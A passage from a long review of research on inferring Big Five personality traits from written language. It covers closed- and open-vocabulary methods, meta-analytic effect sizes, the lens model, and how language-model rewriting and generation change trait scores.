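| Trait | Model and self-report | Friend and self-report | Model and friend | Model, six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | .25 | .30 | .74 |
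| Conscientiousness | .37 | .30 | .20 | .76 |
| Extraversion | .42 | .39 | .24 | .72 |
| Agreeableness | .35 | .30 | .24 | .65 |
| Neuroticism | .35 | .34 | .20 | .62 |
| Average | .38 | .32 | .24 | .70 |

With an average correlation of .38, the scores explain about 14% of the variance. For one person, the typical error is about .92 of a standard deviation, compared with 1 for guessing the average. The scores are therefore much more useful for comparing large groups than for describing an individual. Some of the error comes from the questionnaires. The correlation was .34 for people who had answered 20 items and .41 for those who had answered 100, although a 336-item questionnaire did not raise it further.

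On these figures, the model's scores agreed with self-report slightly better than friends' ratings did, but the friends answered only two questions per trait. Park and colleagues note that fuller ratings by people who know someone well usually correlate with self-report at .40 to .60. Averaging the model's score with the friend's rating raised agreement with self-report to .45, so each contained some information the other lacked.

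The model and the friends also agreed with each other more than their correlations with self-report can explain. Among the 745 people with a friend's rating, the model correlated with self-report at .39. If the model's and friends' ratings were related only through self-report, they should have correlated at about .39 × .32 = .12, half the actual figure. Both may have picked up something real that the questionnaire missed. But the friends could see the same posts, so they may also have drawn the same mistaken conclusions from them as the model did.

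The scores were fairly stable. Questionnaire scores usually correlate at .65 to .85 when people retake the test, so the model's average of .70 is within the normal range. Stability alone does not show that a score measures personality, because a person's job, religion and favourite team also last for years and affect what they write about.

The model's five trait scores were less distinct than they should be. Ignoring sign, they correlated with each other at .29 on average, compared with .19 for self-reports. The largest gap was between agreeableness and conscientiousness, which correlated at .44 in the model's scores and .17 in self-reports. Park and colleagues suggest that the models for these two traits rely on the same words, with "great" and "wonderful" counting toward both traits and swear words counting against both. Removing the shared words would probably separate the traits better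 but make the predictions less accurate. The overlap is a problem when checking a judge model, which may confuse the same two traits.

Comparisons with other measures also show where the model's scores differ from the traits. Of 70 correlations with outcomes such as life satisfaction and number of friends, 60 had the same sign for the model's scores as for self-reports. However, self-reported conscientiousness correlated with impulsiveness at −.43, while the model's conscientiousness score correlated with it at only −.10. Part of that gap exists because impulsiveness was also measured by questionnaire, and people tend to answer questionnaires consistently. Self-reported agreeableness had almost no relation to liberal politics (−.01), but the model's agreeableness score correlated with it at −.19. One possible reason is that religious words raise the model's agreeableness score, and religious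 users may have been more conservative.

### Traits derived from language itself

Park and colleagues taught their models to reproduce the Big Five. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, asked instead which lasting differences between people emerge from words alone. They made a table with a row for each of 49,139 American Facebook users and a column for each word, leaving out very common ones such as "the". They then applied factor analysis, the technique that psychologists had used to derive the Big Five from people's ratings of themselves on lists of adjectives:

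M = FL + E

M is the table of word use, F contains each person's scores on a small number of factors, L contains how strongly each word is associated with each factor, and E is what the factors don't explain. One standard test suggested three factors, but Kulkarni and colleagues extracted five so they could compare them directly with the Big Five.

One factor separated people with a rich vocabulary and a taste for deep conversation from people who wrote about school, work and the weekend. Another reflected the language of teenagers. A third had swear words at one end and family, work and relaxation at the other. Of the remaining two, one reflected a liberal outlook and the other reflected Facebook habits such as asking friends to repost a message.

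These factors overlap little with the Big Five. In the preprint of the paper, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2017) report that the strongest correlation was −.29, between the swearing factor and conscientiousness, and that all others were between −.18 and .18. The main differences in people's word use therefore do not match the five traits that a judge model usually rates, and a trained trait model has to detect a weak signal among much larger differences in age, education and interests.

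The language factors predicted some outcomes outside questionnaires better than the Big Five did. Their correlation with income was .36, compared with .04 for the Big Five, and their correlation with intelligence test scores was .36, compared with .18. Some of the correlation with income came from age and gender, which alone predicted income at .28. After the researchers removed the effects of age and gender from the factors, the correlation fell to .29. The Big Five better predicted life satisfaction (.49 against .17) and depression (.41 against .29), both measured by questionnaire.

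Four of the five factors were fairly stable over time. The fifth, for Facebook habits, was less stable, and Kulkarni and colleagues think it may reflect being new to the site. The factors also changed little when the researchers repeated the analysis without a random fifth of the users, with an average correlation of .94 between matching factors.

### Closed and open vocabularies on the same posts

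Eichstaedt and colleagues compared three closed-vocabulary programs with open-vocabulary methods on the same 65,896 people. The programs were LIWC2015, the General Inquirer, which dates from the 1960s, and DICTION, which analyses political speeches. DICTION predicted Big Five scores with an average correlation of .23, LIWC with .28 and the General Inquirer with .29. An open-vocabulary method using 2,000 topics reached .37, and the model by Park and colleagues, which adds words and phrases, reached .38. After adjustment for the number of features, the 2,000 topics still explained somewhat more of the variance than LIWC's 73 categories, 11% compared with 8%.

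Schwartz and colleagues had found a similar gap with the older LIWC2007. Its categories predicted the five traits at .21 to .29, compared with .31 to .42 for words, phrases and topics together. Adding LIWC to these open-vocabulary features did not improve prediction in this sample.

The two kinds of analysis mostly agreed on the broad patterns, but the open-vocabulary results were more specific. LIWC linked openness to words about thinking and to signs of complex sentences, while the topics showed that open people were writing about art, poetry and the universe. The dictionaries also linked men's language to hostility and aggression. The topics showed that much of this language came from sport, competition and political debate, in which "fight" and "battle" need not express anger.

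Dictionaries have an advantage over topics with function words. People use these words whatever the subject, so researchers usually leave them out when they build topics. Yet in the posts studied, 96 words, most of them function words, made up more than half of the words people wrote. Eichstaedt and colleagues recommend adding the 200 most common words, or a dictionary of function words, to any analysis that relies on topics.

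Dictionaries also need fewer people and less text. The table shows roughly how much data Eichstaedt and colleagues needed to find a useful number of features associated with a trait, averaged across the Big Five.

| Features sought | People needed, with about 4,100 words each | Words needed from each of 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 73 LIWC categories | 750 | 170 |
| 100 of 2,000 topics | 1,000 | 300 |
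| 200 of 11,894 words and phrases | 3,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 |

With only 150 people, no feature of any kind had a significant link to personality, however much those people had written. Finding 100 topics linked to openness took 550 people, while neuroticism required 1,800. The targets of 10, 100 and 200 are somewhat arbitrary. Ten is 14% of the LIWC categories, but 200 is less than 2% of the words and phrases, so the table may understate how much more data single words need.

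These figures apply to finding new links. A researcher who applies a finished model does not need thousands of writers, but still needs enough text from each one. A common rule of thumb for building topics with LDA is at least 50 documents per topic, or 100,000 documents for 2,000 topics. A team with a few hundred essays could not build that many topics, but it can download the Facebook topics and apply them.

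*DLATK* (Schwartz, Giorgi and colleagues, 2017) presents the Differential Language Analysis ToolKit, a free Python package that splits text into words, builds topics and fits predictive models. It can also apply dictionaries and combine language with other information about the writers. Eichstaedt and colleagues used it in their comparison, and they recommend using dictionaries to show the broad pattern and topics to explain it. *Head versus heart*, a study of loneliness and depression, did this with about 3.5 million Facebook posts.

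### What the training sample fixes in the weights

A trained trait model applies the same weights to any text, and those weights reflect the circumstances of the people whose writing it was trained on. The myPersonality users wrote to all their Facebook friends at once and could choose which parts of their lives to show. Park and colleagues warn that their models need new checks before anyone applies them to Twitter, other kinds of Facebook writing or text from outside social media.

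The users were also young. Half of those in the study by Park and colleagues were 20 or under, and 63% were women. Differential language analysis controls for age and gender, but the models that predict traits usually do not. Schwartz and colleagues used only language features in their models, and those features predicted age at .84 and gender with 92% accuracy, but no trait above .42. If conscientiousness rises with age, such a model can raise its estimate of the trait whenever someone sounds older. This improves accuracy among similar users, but it underestimates the conscientiousness of a careful person who writes like a teenager.

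The period matters because language changes. "Sick" can be a complaint or, as slang, praise, and its weight reflects the mix of meanings among Facebook users between 2009 and 2011. Expressions that became common after 2011 may have no weight. An open-vocabulary method can learn them only if researchers refit it to newer writing by people with known trait scores.

The influence of topic may be the hardest of these limits to notice. Park and colleagues found that low extraversion scores went with "computer", "book" and "chemistry", and with tentative words such as "probably" and "apparently". People on Facebook chose what to write about, so writing about chemistry rather than a party was itself a sign of personality. An assigned topic removes that choice. An extravert's chemistry homework would contain several of the words linked to low extraversion and no mention of parties. The same problem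 arises when a language model answers a user's question.

Even the links between broad word categories and traits can change from one kind of writing to another. When Schwartz and colleagues compared their LIWC results for Facebook users with those of an earlier study of bloggers, most of the correlations had the same sign, but about half of those for openness had the opposite sign. Weights learned from the bloggers would therefore have moved many Facebook users' openness scores in the wrong direction.

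## How well word use reveals personality in people

The argument from agreement assumes that word measures track people's traits. To measure how strong the links are, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), in *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, combined the results of 31 samples with a total of 85,724 people. Their meta-analysis covers the 260 pairings of the Big Five traits with 52 LIWC measures, nearly all of which are word categories.

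Word use was weakly linked to self-reported personality. The strongest word category for each trait correlated with it at .08 to .14, and the categories together explained 5.1% of the variance on average. The links with observer ratings were much stronger, and the corresponding figures were .18 to .39 and 38.5%. Only 20 of the 260 pairs of category and trait showed a link in both kinds of rating.

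Koutsoumpis and colleagues corrected these figures for random error in the personality ratings, which weakens any correlation. The correction estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

ρ = r ÷ √reliability

With a reliability of .80, for example, an observed correlation of .10 becomes .11. A researcher who compares word counts with real questionnaire scores will see the uncorrected correlations. The table gives these correlations, which come from the supplement to the meta-analysis.

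| Trait | Strongest link with self-report | Variance explained | Strongest link with observer rating | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | long words, .09 | 5.0% | length of text, .14 | 19.8% |
| Conscientiousness | negative emotion, −.10 | 3.9% | swear words, −.28 | 29.7% |
| Extraversion | social words, .07 | 2.8% | length of text, .27 | 26.7% |
| Agreeableness | anger, −.11 | 4.1% | swear words, −.32 | 26.7% |
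| Emotional stability | negative emotion, −.11 | 3.2% | "I" words, −.24 | 18.1% |

Positive emotion words, an obvious marker for extraversion, correlated with it at .06 in self-reports and .14 in observer ratings.

### The lens model

Psychologists describe this contrast with the lens model, which comes from Egon Brunswik's work. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025) presents it as a framework for understanding how people perceive one another. An observer cannot see a trait directly and must infer it from cues, such as how often someone swears. Cue validity is how strongly a cue correlates with the author's trait, which this research usually measures by self-report. Cue use is how strongly the same cue correlates with observers' judgments of the trait.

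A cue can be valid but little used by observers, or the reverse. Swearing is both valid and heavily used, with a corrected correlation with conscientiousness of −.11 in self-reports and −.35 in observer ratings. "I" words had a small negative correlation with self-reported openness (−.07) but none with observer-rated openness.

Some word cues even correlate with self-ratings and observer ratings in opposite directions. People who used more tentative words, such as "maybe", described themselves as slightly less conscientious (−.06), but observers saw them as more conscientious (.13), perhaps because hedging seems careful. Extraverts used slightly fewer negative emotion words than introverts (−.03), but observers rated people who used more of them as more extraverted (.12).

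Koutsoumpis and colleagues call the 20 pairs that held for both kinds of rating the "kernel of truth". They include swearing and anger for low agreeableness, "I" words for low emotional stability, and words about friends for extraversion. To count, a pair needed a statistically significant corrected correlation of at least .05 in size for both kinds of rating. The observer ratings covered only five samples and 1,637 people, so some real links probably did not qualify.

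The lens model also shows how much word categories can contribute to agreement between authors and observers. The contribution is

R(self) × R(observer) × G

where each R is the square root of the variance explained, and G is the correlation between the word score that best predicts self-reports and the one that best predicts observer ratings. The average uncorrected variance explained was 3.8% for self-reports and 24.2% for observer ratings, so the two R values are about .19 and .49. Even if G were 1, the categories could account for a correlation of only about .10 between the two ratings. Any further agreement has to come from things the categories miss, such as what the sentences mean.

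Studies of human readers are consistent with this pattern for four of the five traits. *Perceptions of personality in text-based media and OSN* (Tskhay and Rule, 2014) combined 30 studies in which strangers judged people from their writing or online social network (OSN) profiles. The table shows the results for writing alone, from eight or nine studies per trait. The figures are on a transformed scale, but at these sizes they are nearly the same as correlations.

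| Trait | One reader with other readers | Readers with the author's measured trait |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .30 | .33 |
| Openness | .21 | .07 |
| Agreeableness | .26 | .03 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .11 |
| Neuroticism | .21 | .07 |

Studies usually measured the trait by self-report, and some combined this with ratings by people who knew the author. Readers shared an impression of the author's agreeableness, but it was almost unrelated to the measured trait. Extraversion is the exception, but its estimate of .33 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval .01 to .65).

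### Checking the variance explained

Squaring the separate correlations and adding them up would not give the variance explained, because the categories overlap. In a regression on standardized scores, the formula is

R² = Σ βⱼrⱼ

where rⱼ is a category's correlation with the trait and βⱼ is its weight once the regression has allowed for the other categories. Koutsoumpis and colleagues had to drop the general emotion category because it correlated at .87 with positive emotion and made the calculation fail.

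Part of the gap between 5.1% for self-reports and 38.5% for observer ratings comes from the correction for unreliable ratings. The correction raised the self-report figure by about a third, from 3.8%, and the observer figure by more than half, from 24.2%. Where a study did not report the reliability of its ratings, the researchers used a value from other studies or the questionnaire's manual. One ten-item questionnaire has reliabilities of only .40 to .50 for three of the traits, which leads to a large correction.

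The figures also depend on which categories go into the regression. The main figures match the supplement's results for narrow categories. Adding the broad categories raised the self-report figure only slightly, to 5.3%, but raised the observer figure to 48.0%. For agreeableness, the uncorrected observer figure rose from 26.7% to 45.1%. LIWC's broad categories largely repeat words from the narrow ones, so such a large increase suggests that the estimate is unstable.

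With 51 categories and a single sample of 1,637 people, chance would produce an R² of about 3%. The error is probably larger, because the five observer samples disagreed. For example, the confidence interval for the correlation between swearing and agreeableness runs from −.71 to −.07. Some observer samples were recorded speech, while 21 of the 25 self-report samples were written, so the two sets of figures partly describe different kinds of language.

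The 38.5% figure is therefore much less precise than it looks. The difference between self-reports and observer ratings is probably real, since the uncorrected figures still differ sixfold, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Self-report or observer rating

These results suggest that a word measure captures how an author comes across far better than how the author describes themselves. This is partly because a stranger who has read only someone's blog must rate them from it, so the rating and the word counts draw on the same words. A blogger answering a questionnaire can also think of work, family and years of behaviour that the blog doesn't mention. *Multimodal personality assessment from audio, visual, and verbal features* (2024), a doctoral dissertation from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, concludes that this difference in context is the main explanation for the gap.

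Neither self-ratings nor other people's ratings are automatically correct. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, from a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, holds people's judgements of personality to the same standard of convergent validity as personality tests. Observers can do very well by that standard. The meta-analysis *An other perspective on personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

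Self-ratings are especially doubtful for qualities people badly want to have. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist who developed the Self-Other Knowledge Asymmetry model describes people rating their own intelligence and looks. Some overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so their ratings had almost no relation to reality. People close to them were often more flattering, but still rated the smartest and best-looking people highest.

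However, these observers knew the person they rated. Connelly and Ones found that seeing someone often made ratings slightly more accurate, but substantial gains required a close relationship. Closeness mattered most for traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability. Observers in text studies are typically strangers, so the accuracy of friends and colleagues is a poor guide to theirs.

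The right target therefore depends on the question. A company that wants its chatbot to sound warm cares about the impression on readers, so observer ratings are the natural standard. A psychologist who wants to know whether an applicant will stay calm under pressure needs evidence about the applicant, and a stranger's impression of the application letter is a poor substitute. Schreiber, Jenny and colleagues (2025), in *A discourse on the use of machine learning (ML) in personality psychology*, ask more broadly whether anyone should expect such personal texts to predict questionnaire scores.

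A judge model that sees only a text has no more to go on than a stranger reading it. A word measure may be a reasonable check on the model's description of how the text comes across, but it gives much weaker support to claims about what the author is like.

### Text length, software and task

Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that the correlations were mostly stronger for longer texts and older versions of LIWC. Average text length ranged from about 43 words per person in one sample to more than 115,000 in another. More words make a person's score more stable, so length should have some effect.

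The corrected correlation between openness and words about the home was weaker with each newer version of LIWC, at −.16 in studies that used LIWC2001, −.07 with LIWC2007 and −.03 with LIWC2015. This doesn't necessarily mean the newer dictionaries are worse, since later studies also used different people and texts. Correlations also shrank with the year of publication. For example, the correlation between anger words and conscientiousness averaged −.10 but moved toward zero by about .08 per decade. Perhaps the early studies overestimated it, or the way people express anger has changed.

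The strength of the correlation between word use and personality also depends on the task. Extraverts talked more than introverts but wrote only slightly more, with correlations between extraversion and length of .23 in speech and .03 in writing. Conscientiousness correlated with anger words at −.15 in informal language but only −.05 in more formal language. Agreeableness correlated with social words more strongly in more formal language (.13) than in informal language (.05). No single kind of text is therefore best for revealing every trait.

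These examples are among the most extreme results. For each characteristic, the supplement lists the ten strongest of 260 possible effects, and the strongest results in a long list are usually partly due to chance.

Koutsoumpis and colleagues ran LIWC on their own article as a joke. A third of its words had more than six letters, which suggests high openness, and it had many prepositions, which suggests high conscientiousness. They described the six authors' overall profile as "it's complicated". Most scientific papers would probably get a similar score for long words, whoever wrote them.

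The Amsterdam dissertation found that people's behaviour in a job interview correlated more strongly with a trait when the questions were relevant to that trait. But *Exploring the application of a text to personality technique* (2022), a study of word counts in interview transcripts, detected only traces of personality. It concluded that the technique needed significant improvement before it could replace or even supplement interviewers' ratings. Giving some keywords more weight than others did not help.

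### Pooled results for trained models and digital traces

Most applied studies combine many features into one trait score. Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021), in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?*, pooled 23 estimates of how well such scores match Big Five questionnaires. The average correlations ranged from .26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to .30 for openness. These are higher than the correlation of .19 equivalent to the 3.8% of variance explained by LIWC categories, partly because the estimates include open-vocabulary models such as Park and colleagues', which averaged .38.

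The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular study. Correlations ranged from .02 to .05 in one sample of 3,731 people and from .58 to .78 in another of 376. Random sampling explained only 1% to 3% of the variation between estimates.

Studies that Moreno and colleagues classed as using a trained prediction model had average correlations of .42 to .58, compared with .21 to .25 for the rest, but there were only four such studies. Conference papers reported correlations of .37 to .50, and journal articles .22 to .25. Moreno and colleagues note that conference papers go through fewer checks, so the journal figures may be more reliable.

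Unlike Koutsoumpis and colleagues, they found no effect of text length. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because the estimates differed for so many other reasons that they could easily have missed a moderate one.

To put their averages in context, Moreno and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Pace and Brannick of how well different personality questionnaires agree on the same trait. Those correlations ranged from .26 to .66, so the averages for written text, .26 to .30, look respectable only when compared with the lowest questionnaire correlations.

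Other meta-analyses cover digital traces, which include likes, pictures and activity records as well as words. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, found correlations from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. They describe this as the usual upper limit for predicting personality from behaviour. Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, found an average correlation of .34. Results were better when models combined several kinds of data or included facts such as age and gender.

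Much of the evidence in these meta-analyses comes from one pool of volunteers, so they confirm one another less strongly than it may seem. Of the 23 studies that Marengo and Montag included, 17 used data from myPersonality, the Facebook application that supplied the data for the models by Park and colleagues. Moreno and colleagues also included several myPersonality studies.

Marengo and Montag also took the best model from each study, including studies that had not tested their models on new people. One of these reported correlations of .59 to .71 from only 250 users. A different study of 250 people, listed in the table by Moreno and colleagues, found .15 to .20. Testing a model on the same people it was fitted to can easily produce a difference this large, although the two studies may have differed in other ways.

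### Classifying one author

A simple calculation shows what these correlations mean for one person. Suppose a researcher calls an author high on a trait if the text score is above average, and low otherwise. If the scores and the trait follow a normal distribution, the proportion of correct calls is

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

where the arcsine is in radians. Guessing would be right half the time. The table applies the formula to r = .14, the strongest single category in the meta-analysis, and r = .40, a good result for a trained model. It also shows the chance that an author with an unusually high text score really is above average.

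| | r = .14 | r = .40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls across all authors | 54.5% | 63.1% |
| Text score one standard deviation above average | 55.6% | 66.9% |
| Text score two standard deviations above average | 61.1% | 80.9% |

A researcher using only anger words would classify about 54 or 55 authors out of 100 correctly for agreeableness. The trained model would classify 63 correctly, which is useful but still leaves 37 errors. It is much more reliable for extreme scores, but only about one author in 44 scores at least two standard deviations above average. Marengo and Montag conclude that such predictions are not accurate enough for assessing individuals.

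### Whether word lists age

Newer versions of LIWC gave weaker results in some cases, but those studies differed in too many ways to show whether a word list becomes less accurate with age. Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, compared an old list and a new one on the same texts. They asked 317 university students, 19 years old on average, to describe themselves in about 500 words and fill in a Big Five questionnaire. The students then suggested words for people who are high or low on each trait.

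After removing rare and ambiguous suggestions, Karl and Fischer had a list of 671 terms. They compared it with 405 terms from a list of personality adjectives about 40 years old. The two lists overlapped by less than 20%, with the lowest overlap for agreeableness and neuroticism (both about 15%). When they counted the terms in the students' self-descriptions, the scores from the two lists correlated at only .28 on average.

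Words for the positive end of each trait had an average correlation with self-report of .19 in the new list and .12 in the old one. But the difference was statistically significant only for conscientiousness (.18 against .04) and openness (.24 against .06). Words for the opposite end did about equally well in both lists, and the old list was slightly better on agreeableness.

The age of the word lists is only one possible reason for these differences. The new list came from the same students whose texts it scored, so it may have fitted their local vocabulary better than any outside list could, even a recent one. It was also longer, with 143 terms for openness compared with 22. The researchers' descriptions of the traits also influenced the students, who were about four times as likely to suggest a word that appeared in them. Without those words, the correlation for openness fell from .24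 to .16. To isolate the effect of age, researchers would need to collect lists in the same way at different times and test each on texts from each period.

The study gives more reason to worry that word lists omit relevant terms than that their terms are outdated. A list can score only the words it contains, and two reasonable lists of trait words shared few of them. Trait adjectives may also become outdated faster than other dictionary entries, such as the many pronouns and articles that LIWC counts, which change slowly.

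Even the new list matched self-reports only weakly, although the students had been asked to describe their own personalities. People can describe themselves at length without using any of the words on a list.

### What small correlations allow

Researchers who use word measures can reply that many of their questions are about groups rather than individuals, a point Marengo and Montag make about digital traces. Averaging the scores of many people largely cancels out individual errors, so a weak measure can become useful.

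Suppose that two groups differ by half a standard deviation on a trait, and that a word score correlates with the trait at r. If the groups' word use differs only because of the trait, the chance that the word score puts the two groups in the right order is roughly

Φ(0.5 × r × √(n ÷ 2))

where n is the number of people in each group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a standardized difference into a probability. With 100 people per group, the order is right 69% of the time for r = .14 and 92% of the time for r = .40. With 1,000 per group, the weaker measure reaches 94% and the stronger one is almost never wrong.

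Longer texts help for a similar reason, but only up to a point. The meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues corrects its correlations for unreliable questionnaires but not for unreliable word counts. If a category's score had a reliability of .50 in the texts studied, a correlation of .14 could rise to .14 ÷ √.50, or about .20, with unlimited text from each person. It would still be far from a perfect correlation because people with the same trait level use different words, however much they write.

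The calculation for groups also assumes that only the trait affects their words. If one group wrote complaints and the other wrote thank-you notes, adding more people would only make a misleading difference look more certain.

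## What changes when a language model wrote the text

The evidence that word measures track personality traits comes from human writing. The argument from agreement works only if these measures also track traits in text written by a language model. The simplest case is text that a model writes without a persona prompt.

### What the same score has to mean

Psychologists meet a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to people in two countries. An item about enjoying parties may reveal extraversion in one country and mostly religious observance in the other. Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same thing in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between them. The usual model of a score is a straight line:

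score = a + b × trait + error

The intercept, a, is the expected score of someone with an average level of the trait. The loading, b, is how much the score rises with the trait. Under strong invariance, the intercept, the loading and the size of the errors match across the groups. Metric invariance requires only that the loading match.

Suppose that in people an agreeableness score has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 0.4, with the trait in standard deviations, and that habitual politeness adds 1.0 to the score of everything a model writes. A person would need to be 2.5 standard deviations above average to have an expected score of 1.0, so comparing the model with people would greatly overestimate its agreeableness. The score could still rank equally polite models, because 1.0 is added for each, but if the loading fell to zero, the ranking would be noise. A correlation between a word measure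 and a judge model therefore depends mainly on the loading, while a claim that models are more agreeable than people also requires the intercept to be the same for both.

When a person wrote the text, researchers can check conclusions about a trait against other evidence, such as friends' ratings. When a model wrote it, they have not agreed on whether the trait would belong to the model as a whole, the assistant character it usually presents, or a single text. If a test does not measure a trait the same way in models and people (a failure of invariance), the scores alone do not show why. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if it exists there at all.

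Human ratings of the text could substitute for a true trait score. They suit questions about how a chatbot comes across, and for human writers, word counts correlate much more strongly with observers' impressions than with self-reports. But these ratings cannot show that the impression predicts anything else about the model. A more demanding test is whether text scores predict behaviour in unrelated tasks. For example, a model whose text scores as more conscientious than another's might also check its calculations more often. Researchers would have to decide in advance which behaviour counts, and they would need many models because each supplies only one data point.

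### Rewriting essays by known authors

Another way around the missing trait score is to have a model reword what people wrote. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) did this with 2,348 essays from the collection that Pennebaker and King began, written by students who had also completed a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini either rephrased each essay or rewrote it with better grammar. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 and added ten prompts, such as requests for clarity or a formal tone.

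In both studies, the researchers trained classifiers on original essays to predict whether an author was above or below the median on a trait. They then tested the classifiers on other essays and on rewritten versions of them. The table gives the 2025 results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The last column shows the drop in F1 after rewriting as a share of the classifiers' original margin over random guessing.

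| Trait | Original essays | Rewritten essays | Random guessing | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .673 | .615 | .516 | 37% |
| Conscientiousness | .647 | .593 | .511 | 40% |
| Extraversion | .663 | .602 | .516 | 41% |
| Agreeableness | .685 | .640 | .531 | 29% |
| Neuroticism | .618 | .556 | .501 | 53% |

The classifiers beat guessing by only a small margin on the original text, so a drop of .05 or .06 matters. For neuroticism, rewriting removed about half of that margin. The 2024 study describes significant declines as infrequent because most individual classifiers changed too little to pass a strict test. The decline was clear in both studies when the researchers pooled the classifiers.

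The loss may be larger for word measures than the table suggests. Some of the classifiers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the text, instead of word frequencies. Sourati and colleagues found that classifiers using OpenAI's embeddings lost less accuracy than those using word frequencies. In the 2024 study, the few significant changes came mostly from a simple regression on word frequencies. However, Sourati and colleagues kept only the runs that had beaten chance on the original essays. Some of those runs probably did so by luck and would have lost some accuracy on any new version of the texts.

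The 2025 study also compared individual LIWC categories before and after the rewriting. The next table shows some of their correlations with the essay writers' traits, for the original essays and six rewritten sets (three models with two prompts each).

| Trait and category | Original | Range after rewriting | Sets in which the link stayed significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, negative emotion | .19 | .15 to .21 | 6 of 6 |
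| Neuroticism, "I" words | .15 | −.02 to .16 | 5 of 6 |
| Extraversion, positive emotion | .10 | .05 to .12 | 5 of 6 |
| Agreeableness, swear words | −.12 | −.08 to −.02 | 4 of 6 |
| Openness, long words | .09 | −.01 to .07 | 1 of 6 |

Negative emotion probably survived because it is part of an essay's subject. A model that rephrases a complaint about loneliness still has to mention loneliness. Swearing is easier to remove without changing the meaning, and the models removed most of it. The effect also depended on the prompt. The correlation between neuroticism and "I" words disappeared when Gemini rephrased the essays but stayed at .15 when it corrected their grammar.

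Long words no longer help identify open authors if a language model adds them to everyone's writing. In a sample from *Secret Keepers*, a student wrote that it had been raining "for the past 10 days", which a model changed to "continuously". The model also changed "I guess that has a lot to do with" to "which seems to be affecting". Over the first two sentences, the share of words with seven or more letters rose from 15% to 37%.

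Some of the links that Sourati and colleagues describe as weakened hardly changed. Extraversion and pronoun use correlated at .064 before rewriting and .055 after, but only the first figure was statistically significant. The difference of .009 is well within chance error, so it is not evidence that rewriting affected this link.

Rewriting also shifted the predictions in consistent directions. The classifiers labelled the same people as open and agreeable more often, and as extraverted less often. The shift was .52 standard deviations for extraversion, .27 for agreeableness and .21 for openness, and it was negligible for the other two traits. These shifts correspond to a change in the straight line's intercept. Anyone who compared the rewritten essays with the originals would find personality differences even though the same people wrote the originals of both sets.

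These experiments test whether a human author's traits remain detectable after a model has edited the text. The surviving correlations provide little evidence about text that a model writes from scratch, because then there is no student whose complaints it has to preserve. The shifts are more likely to appear in such text too, because they come from the wording the models tend to use. But the models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may edit differently.

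### Why machine scores cluster together

Varadarajan, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistent Lack of Variance of Psychological Factors*, examined text that language models had written from scratch. They scored it with Park and colleagues' Facebook models for the Big Five and with Kulkarni and colleagues' five language factors. They also estimated age, gender and empathy, for thirteen scores in all. The texts included hotel reviews, academic essays and six kinds of writing from RAID, a collection for testing detectors of machine-generated text. Each set had human texts for comparison.

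Varadarajan and colleagues plotted agreeableness scores and found that those for machine-written text clustered much more tightly than those for human-written text. They conclude that models write like an "average" human and fail to express the range of human traits.

The statistical test is less specific than the plots, because a difference in averages can raise the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic as easily as a difference in spread. The statistic, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest gap at any score between the proportions of human and machine texts that fall below that score. For the RAID texts, all by GPT-4, it ranged from .18 to .42 for openness but only from .04 to .20 for extraversion, so the human and machine scores for extraversion overlapped heavily.

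The researchers also had a program sort the texts into two clusters using the thirteen scores, without information about who wrote them. They labelled the tighter cluster as machine-written. For academic essays in English, 71% of the texts in that cluster came from a model, and the cluster included 87% of all the model's essays. For movie reviews, the figures were 75% and 89%. For Reddit posts, they were 50% and 100%, the same as labelling every text as machine-written. Of the RAID genres, Reddit is the closest to the Facebook posts on which Park and colleagues trained their models, so a real lack of range should have been relatively easy to detect there.

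Narrow scores could have several other explanations. The Facebook models rely partly on swear words, slang and talk of parties. Few academic essays contain these, so most will score near the model's starting value, whoever wrote them. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their trait models may not generalise to reviews and essays. The lack of such words affects human essays too, so it cannot by itself explain why the machine essays varied less. But if language models avoid slang even where people use it, the scores of their essays will be even closer to the starting value.

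The way the models produced the texts may also matter. The GPT-4 texts came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, so they lack the random variation that users normally get. If the prompts also followed a common template, the machine texts would be more alike in genre and purpose than reviews by hundreds of strangers.

The RAID comparison is also between one author, GPT-4, and many people. GPT-4 wrote between 1,143 and 1,981 texts in each genre. Any one person's writing varies less than the writing of many people, and Park and colleagues' results show roughly how much less. Their scores for the same people correlated at .70 over six months, which implies that about 70% of the variance reflects lasting differences between people and 30% reflects changes within a person. The spread of one person's scores would then be √.30, or about 55%, of the spread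 across people. If a model's scores varied half as much as the scores of many people, they would be about as consistent as those of one ordinary person.

But single authorship is probably not the whole explanation. In the rewriting experiments, each text had its own human author, yet word use often became more uniform. Sourati and colleagues found that the variance in pronoun use fell by 18% in student essays, 63% in speeches to the US Congress and 65% in Facebook posts.

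### How a narrow range weakens correlations

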